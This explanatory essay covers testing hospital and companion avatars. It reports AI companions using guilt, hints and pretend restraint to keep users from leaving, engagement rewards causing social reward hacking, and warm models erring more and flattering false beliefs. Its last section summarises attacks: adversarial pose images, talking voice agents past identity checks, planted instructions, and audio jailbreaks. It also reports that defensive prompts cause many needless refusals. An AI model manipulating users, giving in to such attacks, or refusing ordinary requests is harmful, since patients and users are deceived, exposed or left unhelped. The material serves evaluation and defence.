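In the best-known early attempt, Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model to create a copy of that person. The copies then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey. They matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, if someone repeats 80% of her own answers, a copy that matches 68% of her answers scores 85%.

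Twin-2K-500, a 2025 dataset, contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions, which other researchers can use to build such copies. The Columbia University group that created the dataset then ran a large follow-up of 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between people's answers and those of their copies averaged only about 0.2. The copies' answers also varied less than the people's.

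These findings conflict less than they seem to. Suppose 70% of people answer yes to a question. A copy that always answers yes will be right 70% of the time without any information about the individual, but its answers won't correlate with people's because it gives the same answer for everyone. High accuracy may therefore come mainly from matching the majority view. A person's responses in new experiments are also harder to predict than attitudes similar to those they have already described.

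*PRISM-X* shows the same pattern. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographics and self-written description. Given the participant's four conversations, GPT-4o picked that person's favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings, collected minutes apart, agreed on the favourite 69% of the time, so the simulated participants closed about a third of the gap between guessing and people's agreement with themselves. When they held their own conversations before choosing, they closed about a sixth of it. Yet their combined scores for the four models correlated almost perfectly with the human scores.

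A set of copies can thus match a population's averages even when most of them misrepresent the person they copy. A market researcher needs only the averages, but the nurse has a single avatar, which has to represent the nurse accurately. These copies were basic, and better methods exist, so the figures don't show the best achievable results.

The copies also differed from people in style. They restated details from their profiles much more often, and wrote polished prose where people sent terse fragments. If the nurse's copy were built this way, it might mention her 20 years on the ward in every other answer, though she probably never does this with her colleagues.

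### When a copy seems more authentic than the original

Rupprecht, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Avatars*, built talking avatars of Donald Trump and Joe Biden. They filled the language model's prompt with examples of how each man responds in various situations, including some jokes. They then compared the avatars' answers to 17 questions from the first presidential debate of 2020 with other chatbots' answers and with the men's own answers in the debate. Judges voted both avatars more authentic than the men themselves.

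A language model did all the judging, playing five roles that included a psychologist, an American voter and a close family member of the politician. Human judges could have produced the same result, because the problem is the question itself. Trump's debate answers were authentic by definition, so a measure that ranks an imitation above them must be measuring something else, most likely how well an answer fits the public's idea of him. A real politician is sometimes dull and sometimes surprising, and a prompt full of his most characteristic lines leaves out both. Lip-sync scores that rate generated video above real footage have a similar flaw.

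Fidelity means that the avatar says what the person would say. The debate answers could have been used to test this, by checking whether an avatar took the same position as the man it portrayed on each of the 17 questions. A vote on authenticity doesn't show whether the positions match. The Biden avatar's reply to a question about his sunglasses illustrates the risk. It described spending half an hour looking for them before finding them on his head. The story is charming and in character, but the language model generated it to suit the part. A nurse avatar might tell an equally charming story about a patient who ignored a swollen leg, and the listener would take it as the nurse's experience.

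### A test for the nurse avatar

The hospital should test how well the avatar predicts the nurse's opinions and habits before the avatar says anything about them. The procedure below is a proposal, and its results are invented.

Staff collect 120 questions that patients ask nurses about the nurses themselves and their advice, such as whether the nurse would phone the ward about a mild rash or wait until morning. Each question has a few fixed answers, so scoring doesn't depend on anyone's impression. The developer builds the avatar from the nurse's answers to 60 questions and never sees the other 60. She answers all 120 before hearing the avatar, since its answers might influence hers, and answers the held-out 60 again two weeks later.

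| Compared with her first answers to the 60 held-out questions | Matches |
|---|---|
| Her own answers two weeks later | 51 (85%) |
| The avatar | 42 (70%) |
| The most common answer among other nurses on the ward | 39 (65%) |

Her own consistency is the ceiling, because nobody can fairly expect the avatar to match her better than she matches herself. By the measure that Park and colleagues used, the avatar scores 70/85, or 82%. That overstates how well it fits her in particular, because an avatar that gave the typical answer of nurses on the ward would have done nearly as well (last row). Her avatar closed only a quarter of the gap between that baseline and her own consistency, and with 60 questions, even that gain could easily be chance.

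Some errors also matter more than others. The nurse should review the avatar's 18 wrong answers and mark any that she would be ashamed to have said. If several of those concern the same subject, the hospital should stop the avatar from discussing it. A bilingual clinician should repeat the test in Spanish and Arabic, because the avatar may express different opinions in different languages.

On some topics, it shouldn't speak for her however well it scores:

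- her health, family, religion and politics
- whether she would take a particular treatment herself
- her opinion of a named colleague or of the hospital
- memories of this patient or any other
- promises, such as calling to check on somebody tomorrow

If the avatar correctly guessed the nurse's religion, it would still disclose something she never agreed to share. A promise from the avatar would be worse, because the nurse would have to keep it or let the patient down. When a patient raises one of these subjects, the avatar should explain that it is a digital version of the nurse and can't answer for her, then offer to pass the question on to the staff.

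The hospital may need very little of the nurse's personality. Her face, voice and way of explaining things are enough for discharge instructions, and a patient who wants her opinion can ask her in person.

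## Getting the emotional behaviour right

The nurse avatar can give correct advice, say nothing the nurse would disown, and still leave a patient with the wrong feeling. The software may select a concerned expression but render one that looks annoyed. It may render concern accurately when the patient wanted a brisk answer. Or the expression may comfort the patient so well that she goes home believing someone on the ward is worried about her.

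Researchers use "emotional alignment" for more than one problem, and each needs its own test. Raters can judge whether an avatar's face shows the emotion the developer intended. They need to know the patient's situation to judge whether that emotion was a good response, and what the avatar really is to judge whether her feelings toward it are appropriate. Progress on one problem can make another worse, because a more convincing look of concern makes it easier for the patient to believe falsely that the avatar feels concern.

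### Showing the emotion intended

The simplest way to control an expression is a label with a strength, such as "concern, 0.6". A developer who wants finer control can set the facial movements directly, usually with the Facial Action Coding System, which describes a face by the muscles that move. For example, action unit 12 pulls up the corners of the mouth and unit 6 raises the cheeks. A smile made with unit 12 alone often looks polite rather than happy. The motion model can also infer the expression from the voice, as AVTR-1 does. A hospital that used AVTR-1 would have to control the nurse's face mainly through the tone of her synthetic voice.

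With a flow or diffusion model that accepts labels, developers often adjust the strength of an expression with a method called guidance. At each step, the model predicts a direction twice, once without the label (v₀) and once with it (v_c), and the system moves in the direction

v = v₀ + s(v_c − v₀)

Suppose that for one number controlling the brow, the system predicts 0.10 without the label and 0.25 with it. At s = 1 it uses 0.25, and at s = 2 it uses 0.40. Raising s makes the emotion easier to recognise, but raising it too far makes the face look like a caricature.

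People then have to judge the result. *Improved Emotional Alignment of AI and Humans* (Lomas, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2024) tested three image generators, using 240 still pictures they produced of people and robots expressing ten emotions, from gratitude to resentment. For each picture, 24 raters saw the name of the emotion and scored the match from 0 to 10. The choice of generator affected the scores far more than the choice of emotion did. Those generators are now obsolete, but the procedure still works and costs little.

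But one weakness of this method for a hospital is that a rater who has just read "concern" will look for concern, whereas a patient gets no caption. Letting viewers pick the emotion from a list would be better. If 20 people watch a clip meant to show concern, and 12 choose concern, six annoyance and two sadness, the recognition rate is 60%. The six annoyance answers matter more than the two sadness answers, because a patient who thinks the nurse is annoyed may stop asking questions. The hospital should run the test on moving clips, with and without sound, and recruit viewers who speak Spanish and Arabic. Lomas and colleagues recruited only fluent English speakers in the United States and Britain.

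### Responding to the user's emotion

Lomas and colleagues also describe complaints about Mindline at Work, a mental health chatbot that two Singapore ministries launched in 2022 for overworked teachers. Users said its replies were generic, and one accused it of trying to persuade teachers that their workload was normal and that they should think about it more positively. Psychologists call this emotional invalidation, a failure to recognise and acknowledge what somebody feels. An avatar could do the same without speaking, by smiling brightly at someone who is upset.

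The obvious remedy is to make the system warmer. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested how this affects reliability. They rewrote the replies in 3,667 message pairs from real conversations to be warmer while keeping their content, and trained five language models on the rewritten pairs. They then tested the models on questions with known answers.

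| Type of question | Rise in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical reasoning | 8.6 points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.2 points |
| General knowledge | 4.9 points |

The average rise was 7.4 points. The gap between the warm models and the originals grew to 11.9 points when the user's message also expressed sadness, and it was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The rises given in the abstract, 10 to 30 points, are much higher than these averages.

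Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the warm models' higher error rates. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, and refused harmful requests at similar rates. The team also trained two of the models on the same conversations with cold, direct replies, and the changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The likely cause was therefore the warmth more than the retraining. Instructing a model to be warm also raised errors, though the effect was smaller and less consistent.

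All of this work used text, and the models date from 2024, so a current model may handle it better. But the result suggests that, with a system like AVTR-1, the hospital could instruct the language model to be plain and accurate and leave most of the kindness to the voice and face, which a text chatbot lacks. A gentle expression can't introduce a wrong dose, though it might make a serious warning seem less serious. Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement.

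The hospital can run its own version of the test cheaply. Staff would take 50 questions about medicines and write each in four versions: plain, with a sentence saying the patient feels low, with a mistaken belief about the drug, and with both. If the avatar makes more mistakes when the patient feels low, the hospital shouldn't release it, however kind it looks. The test would also catch some of the flattery that a patient's profile can encourage.

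The patient's face is a poor basis for any of this, as the embarrassed grin described earlier shows. Her words are better evidence, and the avatar can always ask her how she feels.

### AVATAR therapy

Kindness isn't always the right response. In AVATAR therapy, a treatment for people who hear distressing voices, the digital figure starts out hostile. The patient and therapist design its face and voice to match the voice the patient hears, which often belongs to a persecutor. The therapist then sits in another room and speaks to the patient both as themselves and, through voice-transforming software, as the avatar.

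In the early sessions, the avatar repeats the sort of insults the patient hears every day. The therapist uses his own voice to encourage the patient to answer back. Over the following sessions, he has the avatar back down until it admits that the patient has some strength or good qualities.

In 2018, Craig and colleagues reported the first large trial of AVATAR therapy in *The Lancet Psychiatry*. They randomly assigned 150 people to the therapy or to supportive counselling. After 12 weeks, the voices were markedly less severe in the therapy group than in the counselling group. By 24 weeks the counselling group had improved too, and the difference was no longer significant. In a 2024 trial with 345 people, Garety and colleagues compared a brief and an extended version with usual care. Both versions reduced distress at 16 weeks but not reliably at 28. The treatment seems to help, but it is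 less certain how long the benefit lasts.

In this therapy, the patient practises standing up to an unpleasant avatar, so a pleasant one would defeat the purpose. Raters comparing two short clips from an early session would surely prefer the friendlier face, and preference tuning would then remove the unpleasantness that makes the therapy work. Frightening the patient a little is safe because she has agreed to it, knows who is speaking, and has a clinician listening who can change the avatar's behaviour immediately. The trials support using a therapist who speaks through an avatar, but they don't show that a language model could do the therapist's job.

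The nurse avatar will never need to insult anyone, but its face should look firm when it has to give a firm answer.

### Feelings that suit what the avatar is

*The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (Schwitzgebel and Sebo, 2025) proposes that designers make artificial systems evoke feelings that suit the systems' capacities and moral status. Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, as a cat does and a car doesn't.

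A design can violate the policy by arousing too much feeling, which the paper calls overshooting. Its example is a parent who wants to buy luxury features for a chatbot companion when the children need emergency dental care. A design undershoots when it arouses too little feeling. The paper's example is a hypothetical AI that has the full range of human feeling and longs to live, but can communicate only through a text box and can tell the user only that deleting the program will cancel its tasks. A design can also arouse the wrong kind of feeling, as when a miserable digital assistant expresses delight at working 168 hours a week.

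Applying the policy doesn't require deciding whether AI could ever be conscious. If no current system has significant moral status, none should arouse feelings that are appropriate only toward beings that have it. For today's avatars, the practical worry is that users will feel more for them than their moral status warrants.

Telling users that a digital human isn't sentient isn't enough to stop them from feeling that somebody is there. Schwitzgebel and Sebo describe a system with an expressive face but no feelings, whose users may react this way even if they believe a label saying it isn't sentient. They suggest that systems unlikely to matter morally should have fewer features such as faces and voices. Applied strictly, this suggestion counts against nearly every realistic digital human, including a harmless one that lets a deaf patient read its lips.

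They do leave room for such an avatar. A mismatch is a flaw in the design, but other good reasons may outweigh it. Fiction and role-play are also exceptions. People weep at films and mourn characters in games, and that's fine as long as their ordinary attitudes return afterwards. This exception doesn't easily cover the nurse avatar, since a patient receiving discharge instructions hasn't agreed to take part in a story. The mother who took Super Brain's avatar for her living son hadn't agreed to that either.

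One objection to the policy is that nobody knows the moral status of these systems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks and remedies, points out that the policy assumes somebody can assess that status with reasonable confidence. Schwitzgebel and Sebo accept that experts disagree and want designs to reflect the disagreement. For instance, a language model asked about its own status could explain why the matter is uncertain.

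This objection is weaker than it seems for the nurse avatar. A patient's most misleading feelings will probably come from ordinary false beliefs, such as that the figure on the tablet remembers her from Tuesday, has just finished a night shift, or will wonder tonight how she is. The hospital can prevent these beliefs without a theory of consciousness. The avatar should never claim to have missed a patient or to be worried about her. It can truthfully tell her that the ward staff want her to call if she bleeds.

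The policy may also seem paternalistic, since adults are allowed to smoke cigars and perhaps should also be allowed to fall in love with software. Schwitzgebel and Sebo largely agree, and suggest that the state might allow clearly labelled, emotionally misaligned products to be sold to adults but not to children. A company could still deserve criticism for selling such a product where the law permits it.

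Another objection is that people are biased towards anything with large eyes and a symmetrical face. If designers give such features only to systems that deserve concern, they teach the public that whatever lacks a face doesn't matter. Schwitzgebel and Sebo suggest combining familiar features, such as a face and voice, with strange ones that are shifting and shapeless, although they admit that users may find the result repellent. A hospital could try something milder, such as a plainly artificial border around the nurse's face.

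When an avatar depicts a real nurse who agreed to help, some of the patient's gratitude is appropriate, even though the patient expresses it to software. A policy for artificial entities doesn't cover this case. The hospital could offer to pass on the patient's thanks to the nurse.

### When use changes what the user wants

Schwitzgebel and Sebo ask whether a feeling fits its object. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, focus more on what happens to the user over months. In a long relationship, the system influences both the user's goals and her feedback, yet developers usually assume that her goals existed before the system arrived and that her feedback shows whether the system meets them.

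Suppose a widower rates an evening with his neighbour at 0.8 and an evening with a companion avatar at 0.6. After three months with an avatar that never contradicts him or cancels, he rates the neighbour at 0.5 and the avatar at 0.7. Spending an evening with the avatar instead of the neighbour is 0.2 worse by his old ratings but 0.2 better by his new ones. If a developer asks only whether he is satisfied, he will say yes, and the developer will miss the change in his preferences.

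Kirk and colleagues leave open which set of preferences should count. They name three conflicts within a person that a developer has to face: between what she enjoys now and what is good for her later, between being influenced and choosing for herself, and between the company of AI and the company of people. They call the harmful version of this process "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to gain a short-term reward, such as longer conversations or better ratings, in ways that harm the user's long-term well-being, even if no one intends it.

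A small engagement reward is enough to show how. Suppose a company scores each reply by

total = satisfaction + 0.02 × minutes the user stays

| Reply when a user says she is tired | Satisfaction | Minutes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints at a secret it wants to share | 0.6 | 12 | 0.84 |
| Wishes her a good night | 0.7 | 2 | 0.74 |

Training will favour the first reply even though the user prefers the second. The first reply gains ten minutes and loses only 0.1 in satisfaction, so any weight above 0.01 per minute reverses the ranking. A weight of 0.02 looks trivial, and the person who set it may never have considered its effect at bedtime.

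The simplest fix is to remove the minutes from the formula, but the satisfaction score can also mislead if the company collects it on the first evening.

### Companions that resist goodbyes

Some companion apps behave like the first reply. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular ones. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers classified the replies. Across five apps, 374 of 1,000 replies were manipulative. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, is designed for mental wellness and produced none.

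The abstract calls these "real farewells", which overstates it, because no human user was leaving. The apps' replies were real, though, and came after only four exchanges, so long attachment by users can't have provoked them.

To test whether such replies work, the team had 1,161 American adults chat by text with a companion for 15 minutes. Each person then said goodbye, received one of six replies, and could leave or keep chatting.

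| Reply to the farewell | Average time spent afterwards |
|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 16 seconds |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds |
| Complaining that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds |
| Pleading that it needs the user | 42 seconds |

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger led people to send more messages in every manipulative condition. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the person had replied at least once more. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to go. Many said so politely, even to a chatbot that had just pretended to restrain them.

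An extra minute in a paid experiment is far from dependence, but a companion app can use these tactics every night. In another experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others, so a company that measures only session length may be losing customers without noticing.

An avatar could do all of this without words. It could look sad when the user reaches for the off button, and a filter that checks only the transcript would miss this. Testers of companion avatars should therefore record the avatar's expression in the ten seconds after a farewell.

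### A month with a companion

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, provide the best evidence on what repeated use does. They found a direction in the internal activity of a Llama model that corresponds to seeking a relationship, through humour, claims of personal experience and shows of interest in the user. Adding this direction, multiplied by a number λ, makes the model warmer or colder:

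h′ = h + λv

h is the model's internal state and v is the direction. The team made five versions, from λ = −1 (cold and formal) to λ = +1 (intensely friendly). They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

On a 100-point scale, people at first found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The relationship-seeking versions were no more helpful at any stage. Over the month, people who used them reported 6 points more sadness on average when conversations ended. That sadness grew, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. Their sense that the model understood them declined. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve psychological or social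 health.

So people kept wanting something they liked less and less. This is a problem for preference tuning on short clips or single conversations, because first impressions overstate how much people will value a friendly manner later. Both liking and attachment peaked at moderate values of λ rather than at the friendliest setting, and the team estimates that the median model released in 2025 is already at about 0.28.

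Attachment also grew with use in other studies. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, a five-week exploratory study of 149 people, perceived attachment rose significantly among those encouraged to use AI tools for emotional conversations, compared with those who carried on as usual.

### What a voice or a face adds

OpenAI and MIT ran the main trial comparing text with voice, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They followed 981 people over four weeks and more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. In the revised version, none of the assigned conditions made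 a significant difference. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but this may be because lonelier people use it more.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's paper on the same trial, reports better results for voice. Among people who used the chatbot for the same length of time, both voices were associated with less loneliness and less dependence than text. But time spent depends partly on the condition people were assigned. If an engaging voice keeps people talking longer, comparing people at equal times no longer compares the randomly assigned groups. The revised result is therefore safer to rely on.

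There is much less evidence on faces. *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents (2025)* compares a voice-only support agent with the same kind of agent shown as a virtual human. On scales from 0 to 10, people rated the voice-only version slightly higher for trust (7.5 against 7.05) and effectiveness (8.15 against 7.2). These are plain averages, and the differences could reflect chance or clumsy animation, but they are a reason not to assume that a face always strengthens the bond. *Whale You Go Green? (2026)* has a stronger design, with people randomly assigned to one of four embodied avatars, a text chatbot or nothing, but it studies environmental attitudes rather than attachment.

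Hamada and Gu (2026), in *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI*, built a tool for the missing experiment. Their software uses a commercial voice assistant's audio to animate an avatar, so researchers can show some people a moving face, some a still face and some no face, while everyone uses the same assistant. They haven't yet measured any effects.

The warmth and goodbye experiments therefore tested only text, and the month-long steering trial used a chatbot without a face, so none of them shows how a realistic face affects dependence. Companies are going ahead without this evidence. Hamada and Gu note that xAI gave Grok animated 3D companions for paying subscribers in July 2025, and that Razer announced a small hologram desktop companion in January 2026.

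### Rules for companion services

China's interim measures on human-like interactive services have been in force since 15 July 2026. They cover AI that imitates a human personality and keeps up an emotional relationship with the user, through text, sound or pictures. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since 1 January 2026. The Chinese details in the table come from the internet regulator's December 2025 draft, so a company should check them against the final text.

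| | China's interim measures, as drafted | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users that it's AI | Everyone, with further reminders if they show signs of dependence | Users whom the chatbot could reasonably mislead, and all known minors |
| Breaks | A reminder after two hours of continuous use | A reminder at least every three hours, for known minors |
| Talk of suicide or self-harm | A human takes over and the company contacts a guardian or emergency contact | A published protocol that includes referral to crisis services |
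| Minors | A special mode, and a guardian's consent for emotional companionship | Measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions |
| Leaving | An easy exit that the service may not obstruct | No specific rule |
| Enforcement | Regulators | Lawsuits by injured users, with damages of at least $1,000 per violation |

The Chinese rule on leaving addresses exactly what De Freitas and colleagues found. California's lawmakers concentrated on children and suicide after parents blamed chatbots for their teenagers' deaths. The Chinese crisis duty goes further than California's, but a user who expects the company to call her father may not mention that she is thinking of killing herself. Referring her to a crisis line leaves the decision with her, but does little if she ignores the referral.

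Both laws rely heavily on reminders, which correct users' beliefs more easily than they change users' feelings. On an avatar service, a small notice beside a smiling face will probably have little effect. The company could instead remove the face for a few seconds and show the reminder on a plain screen.

Chinese companies responded partly by withdrawing products. In July 2026 the *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like custom agents in their assistants, Doubao and Qwen, as the rules' start date approached. These agents let users talk to a character with its own personality instead of a general assistant. Tencent's Yuanbao withdrew similar features. The measures regulate such characters but don't ban them for adults, so the companies may have decided that the feature wasn't worth complying for.

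Like China's measures, California's law leaves out ordinary customer service, so a discharge avatar probably falls outside both. A patient may still confide in it, because it has a kind face and nobody else is in the room, so the hospital should adopt a crisis rule anyway. Unlike an app, the hospital can send a member of staff to the bedside.

### Whether restrictions hurt lonely users

The people who lose most from such rules may be those with the fewest alternatives. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues cite reports that companions relieve loneliness and have helped some users through suicidal thoughts. De Freitas and colleagues, who are not defenders of the industry, cite their own earlier finding that companions reduce loneliness because users feel heard. If a regulator takes away the avatar that a housebound man talks to every evening, he may have no friend to phone instead.

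Withdrawal also harms users. Hamada and Gu describe research on two changes, Replika's removal of erotic role-play and OpenAI's introduction of GPT-5. The research covered 54,861 posts and 1,452 survey participants. After both changes, users reacted more negatively, spoke more of loss and demanded the old version back.

Grief at losing a companion doesn't establish that the companion was good for the user, because people also grieve for bad relationships. In the month-long trial, attachment grew without any measurable gain in well-being. But that trial is weaker evidence about the housebound man than it first appears, because its participants represented the general population and most weren't isolated. The average result could hide a benefit to the few who were lonely.

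Most of the rules don't take companionship away. Letting users leave when they say good night doesn't make them lonelier, and Flourish shows that a companion app can work without using guilt or hints of secrets to keep them. A reminder after two hours is a small nuisance. The harm becomes serious only when a law or a nervous company removes the companion altogether. For adults, it makes sense to forbid the tactics but allow the relationship. The balance is different for children, who are worse at judging what they are attached to and have more to lose if it replaces friends.

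A company that withdraws a character should treat the withdrawal as a risk to its users. It should announce the date well in advance, let people save their conversations, and tell them where to find human help. The character's last message should be a plain goodbye.

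## Testing against deliberate attack

The tests so far cover only people who want the avatar to work, but some people will try to misuse it. A visitor may try to use it to find out what is wrong with the patient in the next bed, and someone who has never been near the ward may copy the nurse's face from the hospital's website.

Testers need two numbers to judge a defence. The attack success rate is the share of hostile attempts that make a system do what it should not. The benign refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The attack success rate is not enough on its own, because a useless avatar that refused every request would score zero, the best possible result.

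### Five targets

| Target | What could happen | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| The model that reads a person's body or face | Altered video makes a live-streamed avatar twist its limbs | Error in the body's position, with and without the alteration |
| The conversation | A visitor talks the nurse avatar into discussing another patient | Share of conversations in which the avatar gives in |
| The voice channel | A request that failed in one voice succeeds in another | Share of requests that succeed within a fixed number of tries |
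| The depicted person's portrait | A stranger animates the nurse's staff photograph | How closely the mouth follows the fake speech |
| Other people's identity checks | A copy of the nurse asks the help desk for a new password | Share of checks that the copy passes |

The last two attacks need no access to the hospital's system, so securing the tablet doesn't prevent them. The nurse avatar is safe from the first as long as it runs on AVTR-1, which uses no camera, but avatars that copy a live performer are exposed to it.

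### How an error in the pose spreads

An avatar that copies a performer depends on a pose estimator, a model that estimates the performer's posture, hand positions and facial expression from each image. *Unveiling Hidden Vulnerabilities in Digital Human Generation via Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested this component. For each image, the estimators output 159 numbers for joint rotation, ten for body shape and ten for facial expression. A standard body model then turns these numbers into a 3D figure.

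Software that draws the avatar from these numbers alone can't tell that the performer's arm was really at her side. Errors also grow along a limb, because rotating a joint moves everything beyond it. If the estimated shoulder angle is off by 5°, the hand at the end of a 60 cm arm is about 5 cm out of place, even when the elbow and wrist angles are correct.

Li and colleagues altered images to push the estimated numbers as far as possible from their original values. They designed the alterations using one estimator, SMPLer-X-H, and then tried the same images on five others. The table gives the average distance between points on the estimated body surface and their true positions for four of the six estimators.

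| Estimator | Original images | Altered images | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMPLer-X-H | 41.2 mm | 58.1 mm | 41% |
| SMPLer-X-S, from the same family | 57.2 mm | 78.8 mm | 38% |
| Hand4Whole | 103.1 mm | 127.9 mm | 24% |
| OSX | 86.4 mm | 89.9 mm | 4% |

The paper's headline figure is 41%, but the average rise across all its measures was about 17%. Percentage rises are also a poor guide to choosing an estimator. SMPLer-X-H had the largest rise, but it was still more accurate under attack than OSX was on clean images.

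The alterations were often visible. Li and colleagues made them to image files, so a real attacker would need access to the video feed. The strongest random noise they tried raised SMPLer-X-H's error from 41.2 to 47.2 mm, or by more than 14%, which contradicts their claim that ordinary random noise changes the results by at most 1%. A bad camera might therefore cause a fair part of the increase in error that the attacks caused.

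They did not test any defences. A developer could try limiting how far a joint can move between frames and switching the avatar to a neutral pose when the estimates become implausible. The test should then include performers who move unusually, because a limit based on typical movement might freeze the avatar of someone with a tremor.

### Talking the avatar into it

The closest evidence on attacks through conversation comes from voice agents, which resemble the nurse avatar without the face. *Aegis* (Li, Chen and Wei, 2026) simulated agents for a bank, an IT help desk and a freight dispatcher, using seven models from 2024 and 2025. Another language model played the attacker, taking roles such as an impatient customer or a confused elderly caller. It made 50 attempts at each kind of attack on each model, with up to ten turns per attempt.

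The team ran every test twice, first letting the agents read customers' records directly, then only letting them send queries through an intermediate layer, without seeing the records. The table averages the success rates over the seven models.

| Attack | Direct access | Queries only |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past the identity check | 13.5% | 0% |
| Extracting private data | 19.1% | 0% |
| Gaining powers the caller shouldn't have | 14.5% | 8.5% |
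| Planting false instructions for the agent to follow later | 10.1% | 10.9% |
| Wasting the agent's time | 56.3% | 57.4% |

An attacker cannot get a model to reveal a record it never received. Neither of the first two attacks succeeded against any of the seven models. For a single model, no successes in 50 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, but the same result across all seven makes a rate that high unlikely.

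Restricted access didn't protect against planted instructions, which worked slightly more often with it in five of the seven models. It didn't stop time-wasting either. The high figure for time-wasting includes agents that only answered questions unrelated to their job, and a discharge avatar that chats about football does little harm. The bank agent also had instructions never to refuse to help, which may have made it easier to manipulate.

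*Aegis* tested only one safeguard, restricted access. Li and colleagues also recommend filtering requests by intent, slowing down callers who make too many, and monitoring conversations so that a person can step in. These precautions are sensible, but the experiments don't show how well they work.

The hospital can apply the tested safeguard quite strictly. After staff scan the patient's wristband, the software can give the language model that patient's approved instructions and no way to look up anyone else. The model shouldn't be able to change a prescription or an appointment, so an attacker has less to gain. If a visitor claims to be the patient's sister, staff should decide whether she may listen.

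Hospital staff should also play some of the attackers. In *Aegis*, human attackers got past identity checks more often than automated ones, apparently because they improvised better.

### The price of a defensive prompt

A defence that refuses harmful requests will also refuse some harmless ones. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, measured both effects on ten open models that take speech as input. They converted 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, a text benchmark, to speech.

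The tests compared two defences. One was a guard, a separate model that screens the speech before the main model receives it. The other was a defensive prompt, a standing instruction to refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones normally.

| | No defence | Guard | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, asked plainly | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| With an explicit order to comply | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
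| Inside a role-play | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Among harmless requests | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| In up to 20 different voices and languages | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| With up to 20 different sound effects | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| **Average attack success** | 24.5% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
| **Harmless requests refused** | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

The averages include the plain requests, which aren't really attacks. Without them, the defensive prompt cuts average success from 28.0% to 7.7%.

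In the two rows with 20 versions, an attack counts as a success if any version works, so the results reflect the attacker's persistence as much as the model's weakness. If a model gives in to 3% of single tries and the tries are independent, an attacker succeeds 46% of the time with 20 tries and 9% of the time with three. A vendor that quotes an attack success rate should give the number of tries. The hospital could have the tablet call staff after three refusals, which would also help a patient whose harmless question the avatar keeps refusing.

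Suppose the avatar receives 10,000 requests, of which 1% are hostile.

| | No defence | Defensive prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, out of 100 | 24.5 | 6.4 | about 18 fewer |
| Wrongful refusals, out of 9,900 | 1,693 | 4,564 | about 2,870 more |

The hospital would accept about 159 extra refusals for each attack it prevented. This tradeoff is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more than 159 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. That may well be true if the avatar would otherwise give a patient instructions for harming himself, but it is hardly likely if the avatar would otherwise swear. If a nurse needs three minutes to deal with each refusal, the extra refusals take about 144 hours in total, or eight hours per prevented attack. The guard causes slightly more refusals per prevented attack, about 168.

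These figures may be too pessimistic for a hospital, because JailbreakBench's harmless requests are probably harder than ordinary ones. The model that judged the answers was told that such requests may touch on drugs, sex, violence or fraud, and was given the example of a story whose main character uses heroin. A question about changing a dressing should be refused less often. If the prompt raised the refusal rate for ordinary questions by only two percentage points, there would be 198 more refusals, or 11 per prevented attack. But patients also ask about opioids and overdoses, so the hospital needs to measure the refusal rate on questions from its own wards.

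The trade-off also varied a great deal between models.

| Model | Average attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fun-Audio-Chat-8B | 17.7% → 4.3% | 14% → 26% |
| Voxtral-Small-24B | 54.0% → 17.2% | 1% → 51% |
| MOSS-Audio-4B | 5.3% → 4.3% | 56% → 75% |

The prompt barely helped MOSS-Audio-4B. It helped Voxtral-Small a lot overall, but when the harmful request came among harmless ones, the attack's success rate rose from 39% to 50%. Anyone who changes the model behind an avatar therefore has to repeat the tests, even if the prompt stays the same.

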